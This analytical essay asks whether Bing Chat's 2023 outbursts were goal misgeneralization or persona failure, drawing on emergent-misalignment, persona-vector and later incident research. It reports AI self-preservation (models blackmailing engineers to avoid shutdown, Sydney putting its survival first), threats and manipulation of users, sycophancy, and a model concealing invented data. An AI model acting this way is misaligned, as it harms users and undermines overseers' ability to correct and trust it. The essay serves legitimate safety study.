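The first three candidates are appealing largely because of what Bing Chat wrote about itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to drawing this kind of inference from a model's text in a comment on Hubinger's post. If a language model writes that it is thinking about ways to kill someone, he argued, that doesn't imply that any computation inside it models that person or ways to kill them. Similarly, the line about its rules doesn't imply that Bing Chat would try to harm anyone to protect them, or even that it is aware of its rules. Wentworth would have counted as evidence text that actually led someone to harm themselves, or that the model had optimized to do so.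 He thought that in most of Hubinger's examples, Bing Chat made a great show of misalignment but did little harm.

Hubinger replied that by "misaligned" he had meant only that the behaviour wasn't what the developers presumably wanted. This answers the objection that he had used the wrong label, but it doesn't address Wentworth's point about aims.

Other commenters challenged that point. One would have bet fairly strongly against the threats reflecting any threatening intent, but thought it overconfident to say they didn't imply it at all, since nobody had a principled way to tell a model's inventions from its planning. Another argued that people who aren't trying to kill you are far less likely to say that they are, so the statement is evidence, even if weak. Wentworth's side answered that an actor playing a villain says such things too. Others replied that the difference between acting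 and intending may not matter much if the actor is convincing enough and can act in the world. A model that has written a threat will tend to write more text consistent with it, and some systems turn a language model's written plans into a robot's movements.

One commenter proposed a test in which the user would warn Bing Chat that reading a certain actor's name could cause them to harm themselves, then provoke it by discussing prompt injection. Someone tried this in about five conversations. Bing Chat usually became annoyed, and sometimes angry, and ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. The result fits Wentworth's view that hostile words needn't come with harmful action. But it is weak evidence, because a model would be unlikely to mention a film actor in a conversation about prompt injection even without the warning.

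Wentworth seems right that we can't identify a threat's goal from its words. In its reply to von Hagen, for example, Bing Chat said that protecting its rules came first, then disclosed some of them. But Bing Chat's inability to ruin von Hagen's career doesn't prove that its threat served no goal, because a threat may work by frightening the reader even if the speaker can't carry it out. We can test a proposed goal by checking whether Bing Chat's replies change when a different reply would serve that goal better.

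In 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, Benjamin Hilton accepted that Bing Chat did things its designers didn't want. But he argued that for misalignment to lead to the catastrophes he worried about, a system needs some coherent concept of a goal and has to make plans to achieve it. Such a system would also have reason to preserve itself and seek power, because these help with almost any goal. Hilton doubted that Bing Chat had goals in this sense and thought that poor or insufficient training explained its behaviour better. He noted that it had learned parts of its job, since it was often polite and put smiling emojis even on its worst threats.

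Hilton's standard is much stricter than Shah and colleagues', which requires neither a concept of a goal nor a plan. Bing Chat could meet only theirs, in which case its behaviour would be goal misgeneralization of a kind that didn't much concern him. Hilton admitted in a footnote that he wasn't sure what having a goal means, and so couldn't be sure that Bing Chat lacked one. He added that this vagueness was also a reason to doubt the argument about power-seeking.

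### Measuring goal-directedness

One way to make the idea less vague is to ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The researchers propose a utility function, U, which is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. They then predict what a mouse pursuing U would do at every level of competence, from random to perfect, and assume nothing else about it. In situation s, the predicted probability of action d is

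π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of the action and β is the level of competence. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. For a single decision with n options, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The score measures how much better the best-fitting β predicts the mouse's actual behaviour, π, than random guessing does. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

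To apply this to Bing Chat, someone would have to choose what the goal is about. It has to be an effect of the chatbot's text, such as whether the user learns a rule, concedes the argument or sends another message, rather than the text itself. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a system that always responds to the same situation in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes reveals very little.

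Suppose the outcome being measured is whether the user learns a rule, and that every reply either withholds the rule or reveals it. A chatbot would score 0.19, like the mouse, whether it withheld the rule in 80% of conversations or revealed it in 80%, because the measure treats systematically defeating a goal as just as goal-directed as achieving it. Researchers would therefore also have to check whether the chatbot tended to withhold the rule or reveal it. If the user already knew the rule, as von Hagen did, the score for keeping it from him would be zero whatever Bing Chat wrote, since a system can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect.

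The published conversations don't contain the data needed to compute MacDermott and colleagues' measure. They show what Roose did after each declaration of love, but not what he would have done if Bing Chat had discussed films instead. MacDermott and colleagues say that observations alone are not enough and that different behaviours must be tried in the same environment. For Bing Chat, that would require having the original checkpoint and system prompt, restarting conversations from the same point many times, and recording how real or simulated users respond to different replies.

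Researchers would also need to do this for both ordinary questions and quarrels, because the score can change with the situation. If the behaviour was goal misgeneralization, helpfulness should predict Bing Chat's replies well in ordinary use but badly in a quarrel, and the candidate goal should predict them well in both. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only on a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal without going over a cliff. They warn that the computation may become intractable in larger settings.

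Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure can be objective. The mouse is alone in its grid, but a chatbot's user is another agent who reacts to it and guesses at its intentions, as Roose did when he asked whether Sydney had an ulterior motive. They show that the calculation becomes far harder with even two mice choosing their moves at the same time. They also ask how to distinguish a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. In the *Avatar* argument, the goal might have been to defend the date, defend any disputed claim, or get an apology. A high score for one goal wouldn't rule out the others unless researchers also tested conversations in which the goals called for different replies.

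## Persona failure: a rival explanation or the same one?

Bing Chat's apparent goals changed from one conversation to the next. It professed love to Roose and took offence at the *Avatar* user. One explanation is that a language model plays characters, and that Microsoft's fine-tuning had selected the wrong one or had barely selected one at all. Sydney's behaviour would then be a persona failure, which could be either a rival explanation to goal misgeneralization or the way goal misgeneralization happens in a chatbot.

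### How fine-tuning selects a character

Text on the internet comes from people with very different aims and manners, so a model that predicts it well has to learn the writing habits of many kinds of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare such a model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. Pretraining teaches the model a large cast, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Fine-tuning then makes the chatbot's replies likely to read like those of one kind of character, a helpful assistant. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

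In its formal version, the persona selection model starts from a probability distribution over possible assistants, some of them helpful and others rude or manipulative. Each training example, which pairs an input x with a reply y, serves as evidence about which assistant is writing. In symbols, the probability of a character c changes roughly like this:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Characters who would probably answer x with y become more likely, and the others become less likely. The result is still a probability distribution over characters, so chance and the text of the conversation still affect which one appears.

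Some invented numbers show what this could mean for Bing Chat. Suppose that pretraining makes two assistants, one patient and one touchy, equally likely. The patient one answers a false accusation calmly 90% of the time and the touchy one 30% of the time, and both otherwise answer testily. They reply identically to cooperative users, so a thousand training examples with such users would leave the odds at 1 to 1. One calm answer to a false accusation in the training data would move the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the patient assistant, and four would move them to 81 to 1.

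Now suppose a testy reply appears in a real conversation. This multiplies the odds of the touchy assistant by seven. If the training included no accusations, the probability of the touchy assistant rises from 50% to about 88%, and more testy replies will probably follow. If the training included four accusations, the probability rises from about 1% to 8%.

If fine-tuning selected a character only weakly, Bing Chat would have been close to a pretrained model guessing what a chatbot named Sydney might write, and the rest of the character would have depended on each conversation. Branwen's hypothesis that the fine-tuning was hurried, with little or no RLHF, suggests something like this. But fine-tuning can also firmly select a bad character, for instance if the example conversations are somewhat edgy, as Parakhin's later remarks suggest.

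The arithmetic is a simplification. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support the strict view that fine-tuning only updates probabilities in this way.

### Role-play and the Waluigi effect

Researchers applied the idea of characters to Bing Chat within months of its launch. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. The system prompt outlines a role, and the conversation then extends or overwrites it. Love triangles and machines that attack people to protect themselves are familiar stories, so a model has plenty of material for playing either role.

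Bing Chat told von Hagen that it would probably put its own survival before his. Most first-person speakers in a model's training text are human, and humans under threat often write about survival. The model could therefore produce such a sentence without having self-preservation as a goal.

The model also doesn't have to settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to be thinking of an object. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

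Cleo Nardo (2023) made a more specific and more doubtful claim in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that training a model to have some property makes it easier to bring out the opposite, because texts that state a rule often go on to describe someone breaking it, and because once a model has a detailed character, it takes little extra information to specify that character's opposite. On this view, Sydney's long list of rules would have made a rebellious Sydney more likely.

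Nardo also conjectured that chatbots get stuck in the rebellious character. A rude person is sometimes polite, but a polite person is never rude, so a single rude reply rules out the polite character, and later polite replies can't bring it back. In the invented example above, the patient assistant's chance of a testy reply would have to be zero instead of 10%. As evidence, Nardo claimed that Bing Chat never returned to politeness in the examples Hubinger had collected.

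Roose's transcript, which was already public, contradicts the general claim. Bing Chat forgave him one reply after telling him to go away, and it later gave him ordinary advice about rakes. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a response to Nardo, also casts doubt on whether the effect exists for simple traits when the training text contains both the trait and its opposite. Politeness, with rudeness as its opposite, seems to be such a trait.

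### Narrow training and broad hostility

These early accounts drew on published conversations and general facts about language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a more direct test of how fine-tuning affects a model's character. They trained models on conversations in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarises the experiment, the models then behaved in toxic ways on general prompts as well. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the conversation presented the insecure code as educational.

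The educational examples are an especially useful control because they also contained insecure code but implied something different about its writer. Someone who quietly gives a customer dangerous code may be malicious, but a teacher who shows students the same code is not. Betley and colleagues called the spread from narrow training to broad hostility "emergent misalignment".

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They gave the model 44 test prompts and counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects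 produced such replies, while training on correct answers did not. For example, when a user said they needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. This suggests that the bad examples did not cause misalignment merely by eroding the model's earlier safety training.

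They also found the effect with reinforcement learning. An automated grader rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than an example answer, so the researchers suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a persona other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy persona".

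### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues found that representation using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers infer what a component represents from the text that activates it most strongly.

The team compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on wrong answers. From 2.1 million components, they chose 1,000 whose activity had increased. They added each one to the original model's activations and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made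 the versions trained on wrong answers behave better. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models, whose parameters are publicly available. Training on bad examples strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for the model's identity as an assistant. By strengthening individual features in well-behaved models, the researchers raised the rate of misaligned replies to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origin of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This directly supports the first step of the persona explanation, in which hostile characters come from pretraining.

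Chen and colleagues developed a simpler method, persona vectors, in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. Researchers compare the model's average activations in replies that show the trait with its average activations in replies that don't:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

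Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait. Marks and colleagues report that this worked for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and that training data, system prompts and examples in a conversation could all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. This makes Bing Chat's behaviour harder to diagnose, because any of these three influences could have produced a hostile character, and the result would have looked much the same to a user.

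Marks and colleagues give further examples of models that fill in a character from a hint. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming that the United States had 38 states. In another test, the Anthropic researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the phrase with making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They think its fine-tuning is extremely unlikely to have encouraged that goal. Roose's request for a secret may have worked the same way, since a hidden name and a hidden love are the kind of secrets that characters in stories have.

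### Limits of the experiments

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the strength of emergent misalignment varied between test questions, and that they could partly predict this variation from the model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning. They also varied the course of the training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. Many models could in principle fit the narrow data, but the training seems to have favoured the broadly misaligned ones.

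The effect also depends on the type of data. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written material, such as insecure code from real projects and people's wrong answers to maths problems, fewer than 1% of its replies were misaligned unless the model had also become incoherent. They think the misalignment that came with incoherence is probably a different effect. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they scored higher than before on most measures of deception and related behaviour.

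None of these experiments reproduces Bing Chat's training. In most of them, researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples, which is misspecified feedback. The experiments therefore resemble Bing Chat most closely if Microsoft's examples were somewhat sharp in tone. In that case, the chatbot could have come to threaten blackmail even if none of Microsoft's examples showed it, because a model can generalize from a narrow fault in its examples to a whole character.

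It is unclear how edgy the training data would have had to be for this to happen. In the mixtures Wang and colleagues tried, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. The toxic persona became more active with only 5% bad examples, before the test showed any misalignment. However, wrong medical advice differs from mild rudeness, so these figures may not carry over. The results with human-written data are also a reason for caution about Branwen's guess that old chat datasets made Sydney manipulative, though Wang and colleagues' datasets did not consist of quarrels.

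A less prominent result fits the possibility that Microsoft's examples were harmless. Before any further fine-tuning, the GPT-4o version without safety training gave misaligned replies on 7% of the test, and some urged troubled users to harm themselves. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written examples raised the rate by up to three times, and most of the added replies were of the same kinds. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can therefore strengthen a bad tendency that a model already has. If Bing Chat's model had received little safety training, this could have happened to it too.

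Microsoft's hidden rules may also have influenced the character. Marks and colleagues advise developers who want to keep a system prompt secret to train the model to say that it can't share the contents, because training it to pretend ignorance would favour a character willing to lie. Bing Chat's rules were mostly in line with this advice, since they told the model to decline because the rules were confidential. But they also gave the model a name and told it to keep that name secret, which fits a character that has something to hide.

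Sydney's character may not have been hard to change. Training a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its share of misaligned replies to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice worked almost as well. If Sydney was a similar failure, Bing Chat would easily meet the condition that it could still do the intended task after a little tuning. But GPT-4o had thoroughly learned to be a helpful assistant before the bad training, and Bing Chat may never have learned this.

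### If only the character has goals

On one view, goal misgeneralization doesn't apply to a character that a model is playing. An author can write a murderer's lines without wanting to kill anyone. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the system producing the characters has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, so that "it is role-play all the way down". Sydney's love for Roose would then be part of the story, and the system producing it would have no goal that could misgeneralize.

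Marks and colleagues call a modern version of this the operating system view, in which the model runs a character much as a simulation runs a simulated person. The view at the other extreme is that the model is an alien agent wearing the assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth, but note that fine-tuned models usually behave like pretrained ones when they continue text outside a conversation, which counts against the strongest version of the alien view.

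The objection is strongest for a model that has only been pretrained. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly discussing that case, and they acknowledged that fine-tuning might break down the distinction between the model and its characters.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the assistant's preferences sometimes affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the chatbot will solve a dice problem (heads) or help poison a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's message, not write the assistant's reply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the task that the assistant preferred, whereas the pretrained model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability. Marks and colleagues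 don't think such results settle the matter, but the results make it harder to assume that a fine-tuned model's aims are limited to the character it plays.

A goal can do harm even if the model is only playing a character that has it, as some commenters on Hubinger's post pointed out. Shanahan and colleagues give a similar warning about a chatbot that plays a character with a survival instinct and can send emails or use a bank account.

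The behavioural definition doesn't require a real desire. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a philosophical paper, describes how readers can use a character's beliefs and wishes to understand a novel without thinking the character has a mind. They can treat a chatbot the same way. If "Sydney wants to win this argument" predicts the next reply well, winning the argument can be a candidate goal even if Sydney is fictional.

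### If training left the character open

On the other view, persona failure can be a form of goal misgeneralization. The patient and touchy assistants in the invented example are like the two parameter settings in Shah and colleagues' definition, which do equally well in training but behave differently later. If training produced the touchy assistant, and it competently pursued an aim the developers hadn't intended, then the persona explanation describes how the goal misgeneralized.

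Not every persona failure is a case of goal misgeneralization. If Microsoft's examples demonstrated touchiness, the feedback was misspecified. If the developers wanted a touchy assistant and later regretted it, the model had learned what they intended, and their choice was the mistake. A character can also be wrong without having an unintended goal. The model that answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century had acquired the wrong persona, but it may still have been trying to answer the question. Bing Chat's persona failure would have been similarly harmless if it had only used too many emojis.

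Sydney's behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization only if its character had an aim that persisted across conversations. A goal that appears in one conversation and disappears in the next can't explain the behaviour in both. The table shows how the answer changes with the definition.

| What the definition looks for | If Sydney kept the same aims across conversations | If each conversation produced its own aims |
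|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that serves an unintended goal (Shah and colleagues) | Goal misgeneralization, provided the feedback was correct | Only if "play the character the text suggests" is a non-trivial goal |
| Behaviour that an agent explains better than a fixed rule (Langosco and colleagues) | Possibly, if Microsoft used reinforcement learning | Probably not |
| An internal search for outputs that meet an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues' learned optimizer) | Unknown without evidence from inside the model | Unknown, and no single objective suggests itself |

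Bing Chat's manner was fairly stable. Users with no connection to each other saw the same repetitive sentences, emojis and readiness to take offence. Its aims were much less stable, even within Roose's conversation. The persona selection model allows for this, because it doesn't require a single character that is consistent in all contexts. If fine-tuning had selected Sydney weakly, we would expect roughly this mixture of a stable manner and aims that depended on the conversation.

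A stable goal might still have guided how the model chose its characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot trained on user engagement that learns to switch characters until one holds the user's interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters did. This could explain why Sydney was a lover in one conversation and a bully in another. But there is no evidence that Microsoft's training rewarded engagement in this way, and the objections to attention-seeking as a candidate goal apply here too.

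Another of their suggestions fits the conversations better. A model may be continuing a whole story, such as one in which a helpful assistant gradually goes bad, without any character planning that outcome. This is close to the candidate goal of continuing in the same tone. The suggestion covers both Roose's conversation and the argument about *Avatar*, but almost any coherent reply suits some story, so it is a weak candidate under the requirement that the goal be non-trivial.

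Bing Chat came closest to showing a persistent aim when it refused to withdraw disputed claims, as it did with several unconnected users. It conceded other points too readily for this to have been a fixed goal, but different users did meet a recognisable character who often defended its mistakes, and cooperative training conversations could easily have failed to rule that character out. For disputes like the one about *Avatar*, persona failure and goal misgeneralization may well be the same explanation. Sydney's declarations of love are better explained as a persona failure alone, because they come mainly from one conversation, and even there they paused when Roose asked about a rake and resumed after he hinted at the subject of love.

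## Later chatbot failures whose causes were published

Sydney's refusal to admit mistakes may have come from faulty training examples or from good ones that covered too few situations, and Microsoft hasn't published the records that would show which. In 2025, two other companies publicly explained their chatbots' misbehaviour. OpenAI attributed a sudden rise in ChatGPT's flattery to changes in its training, and Elon Musk's xAI attributed antisemitic posts by its chatbot, Grok, to a few lines of instructions. Neither explanation is complete, but both are specific enough to compare with the four conditions for goal misgeneralization.

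### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

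OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) recalled criticising this post as "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account OpenAI published on 2 May.

According to the longer account, reinforcement learning used several reward signals to score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

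An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the users' signal gives them 0.6 and 0.8. If the primary signal has weight *w* and the users' signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's combined score minus the flattering one's is 0.3*w* − 0.2(1 − *w*), or 0.5*w* − 0.2. Training therefore favours honesty when *w* is above 0.4 and flattery when it is below 0.4, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

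On this account the first condition fails, because the feedback rewarded the unwanted behaviour. The second is doubtful, because the flattery appeared in ordinary use within days and some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off. The other two conditions seem to hold. The model could still do better, since a change to the system prompt removed much of the problem, and pleasing the user is an identifiable goal that the behaviour served well.

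Outsiders could have judged the model's abilities and its apparent goal from published conversations, and both suggested goal misgeneralization. They could even have plausibly explained the behaviour by supposing that training had rewarded support for users and the model had learned to agree with them instead. Only OpenAI had the information about the rewards that counts against this explanation.

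OpenAI called this an early assessment and suspected several changes, including changes to the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Restoring the old version removed them all at once, so OpenAI couldn't tell from that how much each had contributed. The case counts as misspecified feedback only if OpenAI is right that the rewards mattered.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions to the text Grok received, and that they stayed in use for 16 hours.

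xAI looked for the harmful lines by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. The company blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

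xAI's explanation puts the fault in the instructions. It said that the update was independent of the underlying language model, so it offered no reason to think that anyone had trained Grok to praise Hitler. The third condition very probably holds, since the same model could behave acceptably without the added lines. The situation had also changed, because the model was working under instructions that xAI had meant to retire. But the goal of matching a thread's tone came from a sentence that asked for it, and Grok didn't need to have learned that goal in training. That is a fault in what the developer specified, though it lay in the prompt and not in the feedback.

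This leaves open why Grok followed the lines when they conflicted with its values. Its training may rarely have included such conflicts. In that case, "follow the instructions" and "follow the instructions unless they lead to hate speech" would have earned the same rewards, as two goals might have for InstructGPT before someone asked it about shoplifting. Part of Grok's behaviour could then be goal misgeneralization, but testing this would require details of its training, and xAI's explanation covers only the instructions.

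The company's account also changed within the week. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a first statement about training for truth-seeking and updating the model. The next day, Musk blamed Grok for being too compliant with users. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a different instruction, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added publicly over the 4 July weekend. She thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed as well. xAI's ablations make its later account more credible than an unsupported statement would be, but the company gave no figures for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line.

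A week later xAI changed the system prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to correct another behaviour. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), when a user asked what the model thought about a topic, it could search for Musk's opinions because it inferred that it should agree with him or with xAI. This inference could well come from training that never separated giving a considered answer from agreeing with the model's maker, but a successful prompt change doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

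### The closest cases from 2026

The closest parallel to what may have happened with Bing Chat would be a deployed chatbot whose developer traced its bad behaviour to wrong generalization from sound feedback. No developer appears to have published such a case between January and early October 2026. Two accounts come close. One is about a deployed chatbot whose feedback was faulty, and the other is about a case where the feedback was sound but the behaviour was seen in tests.

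OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", mostly in metaphors, rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then examined the reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning,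 which probably strengthened the tendency.

The feedback was therefore faulty in one setting, and the model carried the resulting habit into others where the reward didn't apply. It generalized wrongly, but from a bad reward. Ordinary conversations without the Nerdy instructions were also hardly new to the model, and a fondness for goblins is a verbal tic rather than a goal. The case is still relevant to Sydney because it shows that a deployed model's manner of speaking can spread well beyond the conditions in which its developer rewarded it. If Microsoft encouraged edgy replies in one kind of conversation, the chatbot could have become edgy in others.

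The second account comes from Anthropic. In experiments with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 and other models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. The longer version, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), considers three possible causes: that training on conduct had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, that the behaviour had spread from other parts of the training, or that the safety training had left gaps. Hubinger, who had collected Bing Chat's outbursts in 2023, was one of the researchers.

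The researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. The models' conduct improved slightly with more reinforcement learning, but blackmail should have become more common if the rewards had encouraged it. The model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was leaving the character it had learned in training. The researchers think that it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

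This fits the first three conditions fairly well. The feedback was apparently sound for the conversations it covered, the scenarios were new, and further training could stop the blackmail. However, when the researchers used their existing model of human preferences to select good examples, they got worse results than with another filter, and they suspect that the model was unreliable in such situations. The feedback might therefore have been wrong here too if the training had included them.

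Whether the fourth condition is met depends on how strictly one reads it. In an ordinary chat nobody threatens to shut the assistant down, so an assistant that would blackmail someone to prevent it gives the same answers as one that wouldn't. A goal of avoiding shutdown could therefore have been consistent with the training, which is enough under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition. But if the model was only continuing a story, it may have had no goal that lasted from one scenario to the next. The same doubt applies to Sydney.

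Reports of real incidents have also become more common. Anthropic (2026) describes a software agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library, apparently to make him change his mind. Anthropic cites the attack as a warning sign of "agentic misalignment", a term that describes an agent's behaviour but doesn't identify a fault in its training. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases under a new reporting procedure. News.at's *OpenAI machte weitere KI-Probleme öffentlich* (2026) reports that in one of them a model invented data that it couldn't find and at first meant to conceal this.

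### How much Microsoft disclosed

Compared with these accounts, Microsoft's explanation of Bing Chat mostly described when the trouble occurred. The table lists the evidence each developer gave about causes.

| Case | Training feedback | Instructions | How the developer tested the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft mentioned fine-tuning but not its content | Microsoft confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine | No published test |
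| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI named the added reward signal | OpenAI mentioned a change but didn't quote it | Restored the previous version |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Not part of xAI's explanation | xAI quoted the three lines and released the new prompt | Ablations |
| ChatGPT's goblins | OpenAI named the reward and reported how it scored answers | OpenAI quoted most of the Nerdy prompt | Compared training samples with and without that prompt |
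| Claude 4's blackmail | Anthropic described what the safety training lacked | Not the suspected cause | Trained models on different data |

Microsoft came closest to giving a cause when it said that the model tended to match its users' tone. xAI described almost the same tendency in Grok, but identified the sentence in Grok's rules that instructed it to do so. Bing Chat's rules, like Grok's, included an instruction to give "engaging" replies. Microsoft could have removed that line and rerun the same conversations, but if it did, it did not publish the results.

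Even the better accounts come from companies judging their own products, and a company may prefer to blame a cause it has already fixed. The advantage of these accounts is that their claims are specific enough to refute.

### What depends on the label

The label matters partly because developers may use it to choose a remedy. OpenAI could remove the reward that favoured goblins, and xAI could delete its old instructions. Anthropic's problem was harder to fix. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced its misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the answers so that the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A developer who wrongly blamed this kind of failure on a bad reward could spend a long time looking for one.

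Labels also affect judgements about how serious a problem is. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) searched the literature, interviewed six AI researchers and compiled a database of examples. Every example of goal misgeneralization she found came from a demonstration rather than a deployed system, and she found no evidence of real-world harm. She called this evidence speculative, in contrast to the strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as literally specified but not as intended.

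Her review mentioned Bing Chat in the section on specification gaming. She cited reports of its threats and of the argument about film times as examples of falsehoods from language models, reasoning that models trained to predict text often produce false text. She added that this classification was unclear, and one of her interviewees thought it was a matter of judgement whether such cases were specification gaming or capability failures. However, a threat isn't really a falsehood, and her reasoning treats pretraining as the relevant feedback. If the relevant feedback is fine-tuning instead, both incidents could be examples of goal misgeneralization.

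The standard references haven't changed much since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites the demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, which Hadshar also used.

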